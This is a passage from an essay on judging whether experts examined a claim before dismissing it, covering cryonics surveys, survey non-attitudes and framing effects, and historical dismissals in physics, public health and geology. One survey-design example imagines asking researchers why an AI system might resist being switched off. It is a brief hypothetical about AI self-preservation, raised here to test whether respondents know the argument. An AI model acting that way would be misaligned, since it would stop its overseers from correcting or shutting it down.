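For example, advocates often cite aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which preserves the fine structure of animal brains well. Technicians pump a fixative through the brain before they add antifreeze and cool it. Coen calls the method irrelevant because fixatives permanently disable proteins by linking them together. That is a strong objection to plans to thaw and restart the brain, but a much weaker one to plans to scan it, because the links hold its structure in place.

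### What neuroscientists said when asked

Whether memories could survive preservation is mainly a question for neuroscientists, and until recently nobody had asked many of them. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024, about 230 of whom finished the survey. They invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, of whom only 12% (33 people) responded, and people listed in the programmes of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, of whom only 7% (279 people) responded. The invitation said only that the survey concerned the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain preservation were overrepresented.

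For the key question, respondents estimated the probability that a laboratory animal's brain, preserved successfully under ideal conditions by the aldehyde method, "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, with one cluster of answers near 10% and another near 75%. The memory specialists had a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that this may be chance. The median was 40% on the harder question of whether such a brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour.

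A median of 41% would be very surprising if the field had examined the premise about memory and rejected it. But the survey doesn't show that neuroscientists expect cryonics to work, because it asks about only one of the conditions for success. *How likely is brain preservation to work* (McKenzie, 2024) lists six, and the survey covers the first, that an ideal procedure keeps the necessary information. The actual procedure must also go well enough, the brain must stay preserved, civilisation must survive and develop the technology for revival, and someone must use it on that person. If the first condition has a probability of 41% and each of the other five has a probability of 50% given the ones before it, the chance of success is about 1.3%. McKenzie warns against treating the conditions as independent, since proof that the information survives would attract money and better organisations.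 Still, a respondent could give a high probability in the survey and a very low one for cryonics as a whole.

The survey contradicts some dismissals of cryonics but not others. It is hard to reconcile with the view that a preserved brain obviously contains nothing worth recovering. But it is consistent with what the cryobiologist John Baust told CMAJ (2012), that customers were buying a lottery ticket with poor odds. Merkle's *Will Cryonics Work?* gives a probability of success of at least 85%, assuming good preservation, the expected progress in repair technology and no dystopian future. Much of Merkle's disagreement with Baust may be over those assumptions.

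The median may not be a considered verdict either. Some respondents called parts of their own answers "wild speculation" in their comments. The three researchers also had interests in the subject, as two work for organisations involved in brain preservation and the third has written a book in favour of it. They showed respondents published findings on the aldehyde method before asking about it, which was probably necessary but could have raised the estimates.

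Nearly half the survey's respondents thought that reading a memory might also require recordings of changing brain activity, an objection that critics could develop. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) sets out the defenders' standard reply. In some operations surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their long-term memories afterwards. Critics who say that memory depends on continuous activity have to address this evidence. It is weaker support for preservation itself, because those patients' brains never went through fixation or storage far below freezing.

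### When silence counts as evidence

Cryobiologists may have had good reasons not to write the article Crowley wanted. Journals prefer new results, and a scientist gains little from a careful paper on why a fringe idea won't work. Crowley (2010), in *An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics*, answers several possible excuses and points out that scientists have written volumes against homeopathy. One of his readers replied that homeopathy can keep living patients from effective treatment, so its critics may save lives, while critics of cryonics mostly spare people expense and false hope. Another said that scientists can test homeopathy now but can't test a technology that nobody has built. A third, David Gerard, thought it reasonable for a scientist to refuse to spend a second on cryonics until its supporters had solved the obvious problems. Gerard remarked that scepticism is work,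 and he was planning to check an advocate's references one by one.

The lack of a published rebuttal may be only weak evidence that experts haven't examined a claim, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a detailed rebuttal if experts have examined a fringe claim and rejected it, and a 5% chance if they haven't examined it. The chance of no detailed rebuttal is then 70% in the first case and 95% in the second. Finding none multiplies the odds that experts haven't examined the claim by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which would move someone from 50% to 58% confidence that they haven't. Finding one multiplies the odds that they have by six. A rebuttal like the strawberry article is much weaker evidence, since experts could easily write it without examining anything.

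Now suppose the claim is so prominent, and a rebuttal so rewarding, that a field which had examined and rejected the claim would publish a rebuttal 90% of the time. The absence of a rebuttal then multiplies the odds that the field hasn't examined the claim by 9.5, and the same person's estimate that it hasn't rises from 50% to about 90%.

Prominence seems to have helped prompt the published rebuttals of cryonics. Hendricks wrote after a long New York Times article about a young woman who had arranged to have her brain preserved, and Coen's article appeared around the time that a 14-year-old's case was in the news. A willing publisher matters too. Coen's article appeared in New Humanist, and King's College London's *Cryonics and the brain* mentions that he chaired the charity that publishes the magazine. MIT Technology Review also printed a reply to Hendricks a month later, which Fight Aging!'s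 *On Cryonics and Preserving the Mind* (2015) quotes. Both magazines are for general readers, so the rebuttals did not have to get past specialist reviewers.

Critics also need an incentive to write rebuttals. Climate scientists and bloggers answer false claims about global warming in detail because those claims affect policy and have rich backers. Cryobiologists had much less at stake. Until their society removed its by-law in December 2017, sympathetic colleagues also had a reason to keep quiet, because members risked expulsion for promoting cryonics. In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) reports that Armand Karow, who had taken money from a cryonics group for research on freezing rat hearts, believed he had lost a place on the editorial board of the society's journal as a result. Mike Darwin was a cryonics leader, and the one who had threatened to sue, so his account needs caution, but the by-law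 is not in dispute.

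## What can surveys show about how far people have thought?

Most specialists never publish on questions close to their own, so a search for rebuttals can't show what they think. A survey can reach them, and a well-designed one also gives some idea of how much they have thought about a question. Political scientists have studied this problem the longest, because pollsters often ask voters about policies that few have considered.

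### Answers without opinions

A **non-attitude** is an answer that a survey respondent makes up on the spot because they had no opinion beforehand. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in a 1964 paper, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, using a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

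Some of those who switched might have changed their minds for good reasons. Converse therefore looked at a question that events had probably not affected, whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. He supposed that some people had opinions that never changed and everyone else answered at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, and their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. People who had stayed on one side would be a mixture of those with firm opinions and those who had picked the same side twice by chance. The model predicted that the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers would be 0 for the switchers and 0.47 for the others, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate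 had a real opinion on this question, though his model fitted the other questions less well.

People who give the same answer in two interviews may still have no opinion. Suppose 20 people in 100 have firm opinions and the other 80 answer by tossing a coin. About 40 of the 80 will give the same answer twice, so about two-thirds of the 60 people who look consistent will have no opinion. After a third interview, only about 20 of those 40 would still look consistent.

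In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such act existed, so respondents could not have had an earlier opinion about it. One third still gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short notice about Bishop's work. When interviewers began by offering people the option of saying they had no opinion, only about one in ten gave an opinion.

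People who answer such questions are usually guessing what the law might be about. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked Britons about two imaginary bills. They found that 15% supported or opposed a "Monetary Control Bill", and 11% an "Agricultural Trade Bill". Labour voters were more likely to support the agricultural bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries. When the pollster YouGov revived Bishop's question in Britain, 18% of people gave an opinion (Jonathan Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*). Labour voters split almost evenly, with 12% for repeal and 11% against, but when YouGov told them that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. These subgroups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

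Sturgis and Smith also found that people who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion on the bills, while people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to. Like the politically interested, specialists may give opinions they haven't thought through, because they feel they ought to have a view on a subject close to their own.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) explains unstable answers differently. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have thoughts on both sides of most issues and answer a question by averaging whichever thoughts come to mind. To test this, interviewers in 1987 asked 457 people in May and 360 in June about job guarantees, public services and aid to black Americans. Half answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the issue before answering,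 and about three-quarters of them showed some sign of conflicting thoughts.

One respondent, a teacher, wanted more public spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview, but evidently had not weighed the two concerns against each other. An AI researcher could likewise think about reckless competition between companies one month and about how easily engineers can retrain a model the next, without weighing one against the other.

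A third group of researchers, including the political scientist Christopher Achen, attributes changed answers to vaguely worded questions. People may have steady opinions but find it hard to fit them to the wording. Each of the three explanations is probably right about some respondents, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that someone has never thought about the question.

### Signs of an unexamined question

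This research suggests five signs that many of the people answering a survey haven't examined the question.

1. **Large framing effects.** A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format that should make no difference. People without a settled answer look for clues in the question or in the one before it. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in, the figure was 73%.
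2. **Instability on re-asking.** People who invent an answer today have no reason to invent the same one in six months. In 1980 only 45% to 55% of Americans gave the same answer in January and June to questions about public services and relations with the Soviet Union, when about 30% would have done so by chance.
3. **Logically inconsistent answers.** Thinking about a question usually involves noticing some of its implications. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century and a 5% chance that it will ever do so has probably not compared the two.
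4. **Heaping on round numbers.** People who have no estimate sometimes say "50%" to mean that they have no idea. A tall spike at 50% may therefore consist largely of people who would rather not have given a number.
5. **Many "don't knows" once that option is offered.** If an opinion disappears when people have an easy way to decline, they probably didn't hold it firmly. In the 1987 study, 38% of the least politically aware people gave no opinion when the question offered a way out, against 4% when it didn't. Among the most aware the figures were 16% and 3%.

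Each sign can also appear for other reasons. A careful forecaster may say 10% because the evidence isn't good enough to distinguish 10% from 12%. A respondent may change an answer after reading something new, and "don't know" may be a considered answer.

Unexamined opinions can also lack these signs, because a default attitude may be very stable. Before 2011, many fingerprint examiners would probably have told a pollster that their method never failed, no matter how the question was worded or how often it was repeated. Converse found that Americans' loyalty to a party was much steadier than their opinions on the policies the party was supposed to serve. Surveys of this kind are therefore better at detecting answers people invent on the spot than opinions they have picked up from colleagues and never checked.

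### Do framing effects mark the unexamined?

Framing effects are the easiest of the five signs to measure, because a pollster can test different wordings on random halves of a sample in one round of interviews. They are common when people know little. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments on the USA Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law that most Americans knew little about. Simple changes to the questions greatly altered the opinions people gave. But framing effects are a useful sign only if people who have examined a question show them less, and the evidence for that is poor.

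In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues published an experiment in the New England Journal of Medicine on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave patients a better chance of living for five years, but about 10 in 100 died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. The participants were 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some read the results as survival rates, and others read the same results as death rates. Among the physicians, 84% of those who read the survival rates preferred surgery, compared with 50% of those who read the death rates. Despite their medical training, the physicians were influenced by the wording at least as much as the patients were.

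The physicians knew a lot about cancer, but they may never have worked through this choice with these figures. Moral philosophers are a harder test, since many have spent years on the same dilemmas that psychologists use. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read such cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. People who read the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad. The order even affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which is often used to explain why killing someone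 as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect.

Philosophers' answers might show less bias if they stopped to think, or if the researchers counted only those with settled opinions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both possibilities on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

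Participants read trolley cases and a case about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Another version described the same programmes by the number who would die. People generally prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Both wording and order substantially affected the philosophers' answers, no less than those of the other academics. The enforced delay didn't reduce these effects, and they were no smaller among participants who said they were familiar with the problems, had a stable opinion before the experiment, or had expertise on the exact issues.

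Other results support this. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone than college students to the framing effect in the disease problem. They also cite a 1998 review of many experiments that found no significant difference between types of participant.

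If a framing effect appears as often among people who have examined a question as among people who haven't, its likelihood ratio is one, and observing it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about which group they are dealing with. The experiments don't prove that the ratio is exactly one, because 15 seconds is a short time to reflect and moral dilemmas have no answer that a later measurement could confirm. But given these results, anyone who wants to use a framing effect as evidence of ignorance should have to show that it is more common among people who haven't examined the question.

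Framing effects may be a better guide to whether people are torn. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 study in which question order shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also said it was very important to them. Other people's answers didn't shift. A philosopher who has been torn over the trolley problem for twenty years may be in that position. Framing effects also vary by topic. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that new wording changed the pattern of support in two of four issue areas.

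A framing effect shows how precisely to take an answer. If experts give a median probability of 5% under one wording and 20% under an equivalent one, nobody should treat either figure as the field's estimate, however long its members have studied the question. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts have also shifted with wording. This is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but only weak evidence that the researchers had never thought about the subject.

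Unstable answers and "don't know" rates have been better signs of how far people have thought. Zaller and Feldman cite two datasets in which people who knew more about politics changed their answers less. In the 1987 study, the option to decline to answer removed far more answers from the least aware people than from the most aware. Both results come from the general public, though, and specialists who all know a good deal may differ less from one another.

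### Better questions to ask

The simplest improvement is to ask people how much they have thought about the question. This would separate a researcher who has spent a month on AI catastrophe from one who has spent five minutes. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, as the philosophers who claimed expertise showed, and many will want to appear well informed. It helps to ask which works they have read and which objection they find strongest. A survey could also use Bishop's trick and include a made-up argument in a list of real ones. Anyone who claims to know the made-up argument well has probably exaggerated their knowledge of the real ones too.

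A test is harder to bluff. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which people try to state their opponents' position so well that a judge can't tell them from real supporters. A survey could use a shorter version by asking respondents why someone might expect an AI system to resist being switched off. An answer about instrumental convergence would show that they had met the argument, while one about machines coming to hate people would suggest that they hadn't.

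A student can pass such a test by memorising an argument without ever assessing it, so passing shows only that someone knows the argument. Someone who fails may still have a good reason to dismiss the argument, because a tested principle can make its details irrelevant. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, let a physicist reject a perpetual motion machine without studying its design. A survey should therefore give people who fail a chance to name such a principle.

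The most demanding method is to give people time and information and then ask them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this into the **deliberative poll**. Organisers survey a random sample of people and invite them to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. They discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. In the first such poll, held in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people discussed crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%.

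The information and the arguments are probably essential. Zaller and Feldman found that discussing an issue before answering didn't make people's answers steadier, though they had expected it to, because people would remember more of what they thought. On job guarantees, the correlation between the May and June answers of the least aware people was 0.45 when they talked first and 0.68 when they answered straight away. Part of the gap arose because many people without opinions had dropped out of the second group by declining to answer. Even so, the study gives no reason to think that a pause for reflection turns a default attitude into a considered one.

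If opinions change a lot after a deliberative poll, people had probably not considered something they learned there. If opinions hardly change, people may have already thought them through, or the event may have failed to engage anyone. To tell which, organisers can check whether participants' factual knowledge improved and whether they can now state the opposing case. They also need a comparison group that doesn't attend the poll, because Converse's results show that many people would change their answers anyway. A large shift could also come from slanted briefing papers or pressure to agree with the group, so it matters who wrote the papers and whether people answer in private.

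A deliberative poll of experts would measure what they think after examining the case, which is the opinion Gregory Lewis wanted a modest person to forecast. Such a poll is expensive, and specialists who give up a weekend for it may be unusually interested in the subject. The experiments that have tried something similar on AI risk used small, selected groups. A cheaper design would give the test of arguments to a whole sample and then invite a random part of it to deliberate. If those who had failed the test moved towards the opinions of those who had passed, while those who had passed kept theirs, the original disagreement would have been largely due to some people not having examined the question. If both groups kept their opinions after learning the same arguments, a lack of examination would no longer explain their disagreement.

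## How have scientists' unexamined dismissals turned out?

Some unexamined dismissals have been badly wrong, but the famous cases can't show how often this happens. They are still useful because their outcomes are known and historians have studied how specialists reached their opinions. The table sorts some dismissed claims by whether scientists had examined them and whether the dismissal was right.

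| | Wrong to dismiss | Right to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly not examined** | Hidden causes could explain quantum randomness; many respiratory infections spread through the air; rockets could reach space | Countless crank claims, such as methods for squaring the circle |
| **Examined** | Stones fall from the sky; continents move | A nuclear bomb could set the atmosphere on fire |

Several of these placements are debatable, and the popular versions of the stories are often wrong.

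### A proof that few had read

Quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities for the results of many measurements. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists believed ruled this out.

Von Neumann reasoned that if hidden variables existed, a large batch of identically prepared particles would consist of smaller groups, and within each group every measurement would have one certain result. He then showed that no such group could satisfy all his assumptions. One assumption was that averages add up:

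Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

Here Exp(R) is the average result of measuring a quantity R. In quantum mechanics the rule holds for the whole batch, even if nobody can measure R and S together. But in a group where every result is certain, the average equals the result, so the results themselves would have to add up.

In *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, the physicist John Bell (1982) uses electron spin to show that individual results can't add up the way averages do. In the usual units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1/2 or −1/2. The spin along a diagonal between two perpendicular directions is the sum of the two perpendicular spins divided by √2. If individual results followed this rule, the diagonal result would be 0 or about ±0.71, which no measurement ever gives. A hidden-variable theory must therefore break the rule within the small groups, and it can, because only the averages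 over the whole batch have to agree with quantum mechanics.

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, published essentially this objection in 1935. In 1952 David Bohm produced a working hidden-variable theory, based on an idea Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. Bell published his own criticism of the proof in 1966. In the usual telling, physicists ignored Hermann and treated the proof as sacred until Bell exposed its flaw. Seevinck writes in *Challenging the gospel* that the proof had acquired "cult" status and that Hermann's criticism had no impact at all.

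Some evidence suggests that physicists relied on von Neumann's proof without knowing what it said. Singh's *Hidden Variables, Non Contextuality and Einstein-Locality in Quantum Mechanics* quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's memories of a seminar in Denmark sometime between 1949 and 1952. After Niels Bohr had left, some speakers attacked his arguments, and his supporters silenced them by mentioning the proof. Feyerabend doubted that more than one or two of those supporters could have explained it. Bell first learned of the proof from a book by Max Born, because he couldn't read German and no English translation existed. Born called the proof's assumptions very plausible, and Bell set the question aside. Even de Broglie, whose own theory was of the kind the proof had supposedly excluded, later admitted that he had overrated its scope.

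However, the leading physicists had thought about the question. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) describes letters showing that Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read an unpublished 1933 version of Hermann's criticism and took it seriously. Von Weizsäcker, answering on Bohr's behalf, conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables but argued there were strong physical reasons against them. Hermann came to agree after long discussions with Heisenberg. *Heisenberg (and Schrödinger, and Pauli) on Hidden Variables* (Bacciagaluppi and Crull, 2009) documents, from published and unpublished material, other discussions of the subject between 1927 and 1935. According to *What Bell Did* (2014), in about 1938 Einstein pointed to the rule about averages in von Neumann's book and asked why anyone should believe it.

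Little of this reached other physicists. Hermann's criticism appeared in a philosophical series that few of them read, and her summary in a well-known science journal didn't mention von Neumann. Bohr praised the proof in a talk in Warsaw in 1938, five years after von Weizsäcker's concession. A listener could not have known that Bohr's circle thought the case against hidden variables also needed physical arguments. Many of those who repeated the considered opinion of a few leaders probably held it as a default attitude.

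Experts still dispute what von Neumann meant. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread him, and Dieks agrees. In their view, the rule about averages only defines the sum of two quantities that can't be measured together. They think his real assumption is that every physical quantity corresponds to an operator, a kind of mathematical object, and that he showed hidden-variable theories must break this link. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of his assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule is a further claim, and he overlooked that it could fail. *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* sides with Bub and Dieks. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *A retrospective review of von Neumann's analysis of hidden variables*, suggest that a mistranslation added to the confusion. Von Neumann had promised to "prüfen" (examine) whether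 hidden variables were possible, but the English edition says "prove". The mistranslation can't explain Hermann's reading, because she used the German original.

Either way, the proof doesn't exclude every hidden-variable theory, so people were wrong to cite it as if it did. They may have been right to doubt such theories for other reasons. Einstein objected that in Bohm's theory a particle in a closed box can be at rest, yet an experimenter who opens the box and measures its momentum finds it moving. Bell himself proved in 1964 that no hidden-variable theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics unless distant events can influence each other directly. People were wrong to believe that hidden variables were impossible, but physicists still disagree about whether they exist.

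### The 5-micron rule

For most of the twentieth century, public health officials believed that respiratory infections spread mainly by touch and by droplets that soon fall to the ground. In *How did we get here* (2021), Katherine Randall and colleagues trace much of this belief to Charles Chapin, an American health officer. In a 1910 book, Chapin argued that the evidence did not support airborne transmission and that worrying about it would distract people from preventing infection by contact. His methods had worked in a new hospital in Providence, Rhode Island, and the book remained a standard guide for decades.

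Health authorities later adopted the rule that droplets larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) fall quickly and only smaller particles can float. But Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, report that the boundary is closer to 100 microns, as William Wells had published in 1934. The 5-micron figure seems to come from the separate question of which particles are small enough to reach the deepest parts of the lungs.

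A short calculation would have exposed the error. By Stokes' law, a small droplet's falling speed increases with the square of its diameter. In still air, a 5-micron droplet takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, while a 100-micron droplet takes about six seconds. Air currents can keep the smaller one up even longer. Yet the World Health Organization was still using the 5-micron boundary in July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. *SARS-CoV-2 indoor air transmission is a threat that can be addressed*, based on a scientific workshop, concludes that the old definitions "defied physics" and proposes 100 microns instead.

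Health officials did accept that tuberculosis and measles spread through the air, and Chapin had considered the evidence available in 1910. But later officials repeated the number without examining it or the assumption that it separated diseases caught at close range from those that travel further. Several of the scientists who wrote this history had campaigned in 2020 for recognition of airborne transmission, so they were not neutral. Anyone can check their calculation about falling droplets, though.

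### Spaceflight before Sputnik

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected dismissals of spaceflight in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He says that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth had worked out its principles years or decades before distinguished scientists rejected the idea (chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017). Clarke calls such mistakes failures of nerve.

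In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who also wrote about astronomy, did at least offer a calculation. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth. Nitroglycerine, which he took to be the most violent explosive, supplies less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that nitroglycerine couldn't even lift itself into space, let alone a load.

The figures were roughly right, but a rocket doesn't carry all its fuel into space. It throws burnt fuel backwards and becomes lighter as it goes. Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant equation in 1903:

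final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

If all of nitroglycerine's energy went into its exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. To reach the escape speed of 11.2 kilometres per second, the rocket would have to start with about 24 times its final mass, ignoring gravity and air resistance during the climb. Such a rocket would be very hard to build but not impossible, and other fuels supply more energy. Bickerton had examined a projectile that keeps its explosive on board, and overlooked that a rocket expels its fuel as it burns.

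Richard Woolley's remark is better known. In January 1956, on arriving in Britain to become Astronomer Royal, he called talk of space travel "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later. Woolley mainly objected that nobody would pay for space travel, and he thought astronomers would learn more from better telescopes. In the popular version, he claimed that spaceflight was physically impossible. His actual mistake was about what governments would pay for, a question on which an astronomer has no special expertise. The American government had already announced plans for a satellite in 1955.

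Clarke had promoted spaceflight for years and had been a leader of the British Interplanetary Society, so he had reason to remember such remarks. His collection of mistakes is useful, but it isn't a fair sample of what astronomers thought.

### Stones from the sky

In September 1768 a stone fell near Lucé in France, and people who found it said it was too hot to pick up. Tes' *meteorite mess* tells a popular version of what followed. In that version, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier told the French Academy of Sciences that stones can't fall from the sky because there are no stones in the sky, and the Academy then declared that anyone who claimed to have seen one fall was deranged.

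In fact, Lavoisier and two colleagues, Fougeroux and Cadet, analysed part of the stone. According to Meteorite Times' *An September 1768 Witnessed Fall*, they identified it as a sandstone rich in pyrite, a common mineral of iron and sulphur. They concluded that it had not fallen from the sky. But their chemical analysis couldn't settle that question, because they had no known meteorite to compare the stone with. Their opinion was also based partly on prior belief, since they wrote that "true physicists" had always doubted such stones.

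Better evidence was available. According to the sociologist Ron Westrum's account, reposted as *A Missed Connection*, the Academy had received three supposed "thunderstones" from independent sources in 1769, and its historian remarked on how similar they were. Around the same time, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Le Roy was trying to explain fireballs, bright objects that sometimes cross the sky. He doubted that solid bodies caused them and apparently didn't know of any reports of falling stones. Members of the same academy were studying fireballs and stones of unknown origin, but nobody connected them.

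In 1794, the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued in a 63-page book that stones and masses of iron come from space and form fireballs as they fall (Marvin 2007, *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*). This contradicted two accepted beliefs, that rocks don't fall from the sky and that there are no small bodies beyond the Moon. Critics attacked him severely. Opinion changed after a shower of stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle in 1803 and the authorities sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* reports that scholars had often discounted earlier reports because they came from peasants. Biot described hundreds of interviews with country people who had seen the event, and convinced nearly everyone.

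The Academy's chemists did examine the claim, but badly. They tested the stone's composition and gave too little weight to the witnesses, who had better evidence about where it came from.

### Continental drift

Geologists examined continental drift much more thoroughly and still rejected it. Mapmakers had noticed since the seventeenth century that the edges of the continents seem to fit together. The historian Naomi Oreskes recounts in *Continental Drift* that by the nineteenth century, scientists had also found very similar fossils and rock formations on distant continents. Many thought that sunken land had once joined these continents. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued instead that the continents had moved apart.

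Continental drift addressed real problems. Continents float because they are lighter than the rock beneath them, so a large land bridge couldn't simply sink. Geologists had also explained mountains as wrinkles in a cooling, shrinking Earth, but the discovery that radioactivity heats the Earth undermined that theory. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, shows that American geologists knew they needed a new theory. In 1921 Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building", and in 1926 Chester Longwell wrote that drift promised to solve some troublesome puzzles.

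Even so, most American geologists rejected continental drift, and some called it unscientific. Textbooks often say this was because Wegener couldn't explain what moved the continents, and the forces he suggested were indeed far too weak. But Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, points out that Europeans had the same evidence and were more receptive. According to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, Oreskes thinks that accepting drift would have required Americans to give up their deepest beliefs about how to do geology. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, summarises the difference by saying that Americans preferred to work from observed physical evidence, and Europeans from the laws of physics and chemistry.

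The usual story also overstates the importance of a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that Americans had discussed continental drift extensively before then, and that the papers against Wegener didn't justify rejecting every theory of moving continents. Evidence from the sea floor persuaded most geologists in the 1960s.

The critics had studied the argument, named a weak premise and given good reasons against it, so their dismissal would do well on most of the engagement checklist. But they mistakenly treated the failure of one explanation for drift as strong evidence that drift had not happened. Their consensus was also largely American, and an outsider who also asked European geologists would have found less agreement.

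### Correct dismissals

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air until the reaction spread across the planet. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the detailed argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from August 1946. A reaction can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it radiates energy away. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react much more readily than was likely, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce over a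 large enough volume. The air also loses energy in another way that this ratio left out, so the margin of safety was larger. They still wanted more work on the question because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor.

The 1946 report bases its conclusion on a comparison of energies, using estimates that err on the side of finding danger. It does not give the probability found in a popular story, in which the physicists accepted a chance of just under three in a million of destroying the world. The story, which Bethe later rejected, comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton.

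This is a good example of a considered dismissal, but careful calculations can also go wrong. In 1954 scientists from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little to the explosion.

Scientists' unexamined dismissals are far more often right than wrong, but the correct ones leave few records. One exception is from 1775, a few years after chemists at the French Academy of Sciences analysed the Lucé stone. The Academy announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines and solutions to three ancient geometry problems. One of these was squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The Academy had received many attempts, and its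 members were tired of finding mistakes in them.

The Academy had no proof that any of these things was impossible and relied on long experience of failed attempts. Mathematicians proved two of the geometry problems unsolvable in 1837 and the circle problem in 1882, and physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. The Academy was right, and hardly anyone remembers the people whose papers it refused to read.

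### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford's remark about atomic power doesn't fit neatly into any of the four groups. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. Within a day or so, by his own account, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split nucleus would release particles that split more nuclei. Scientists built the first working reactor nine years later.

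Rutherford knew more about the subject than almost anyone, and he was right about the method he was discussing, which was firing particles at atoms. A few hits released a lot of energy, but most particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it produced. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, which later made a chain reaction practical. According to newspaper reports of the speech, he also limited his judgment to the means and knowledge then available.

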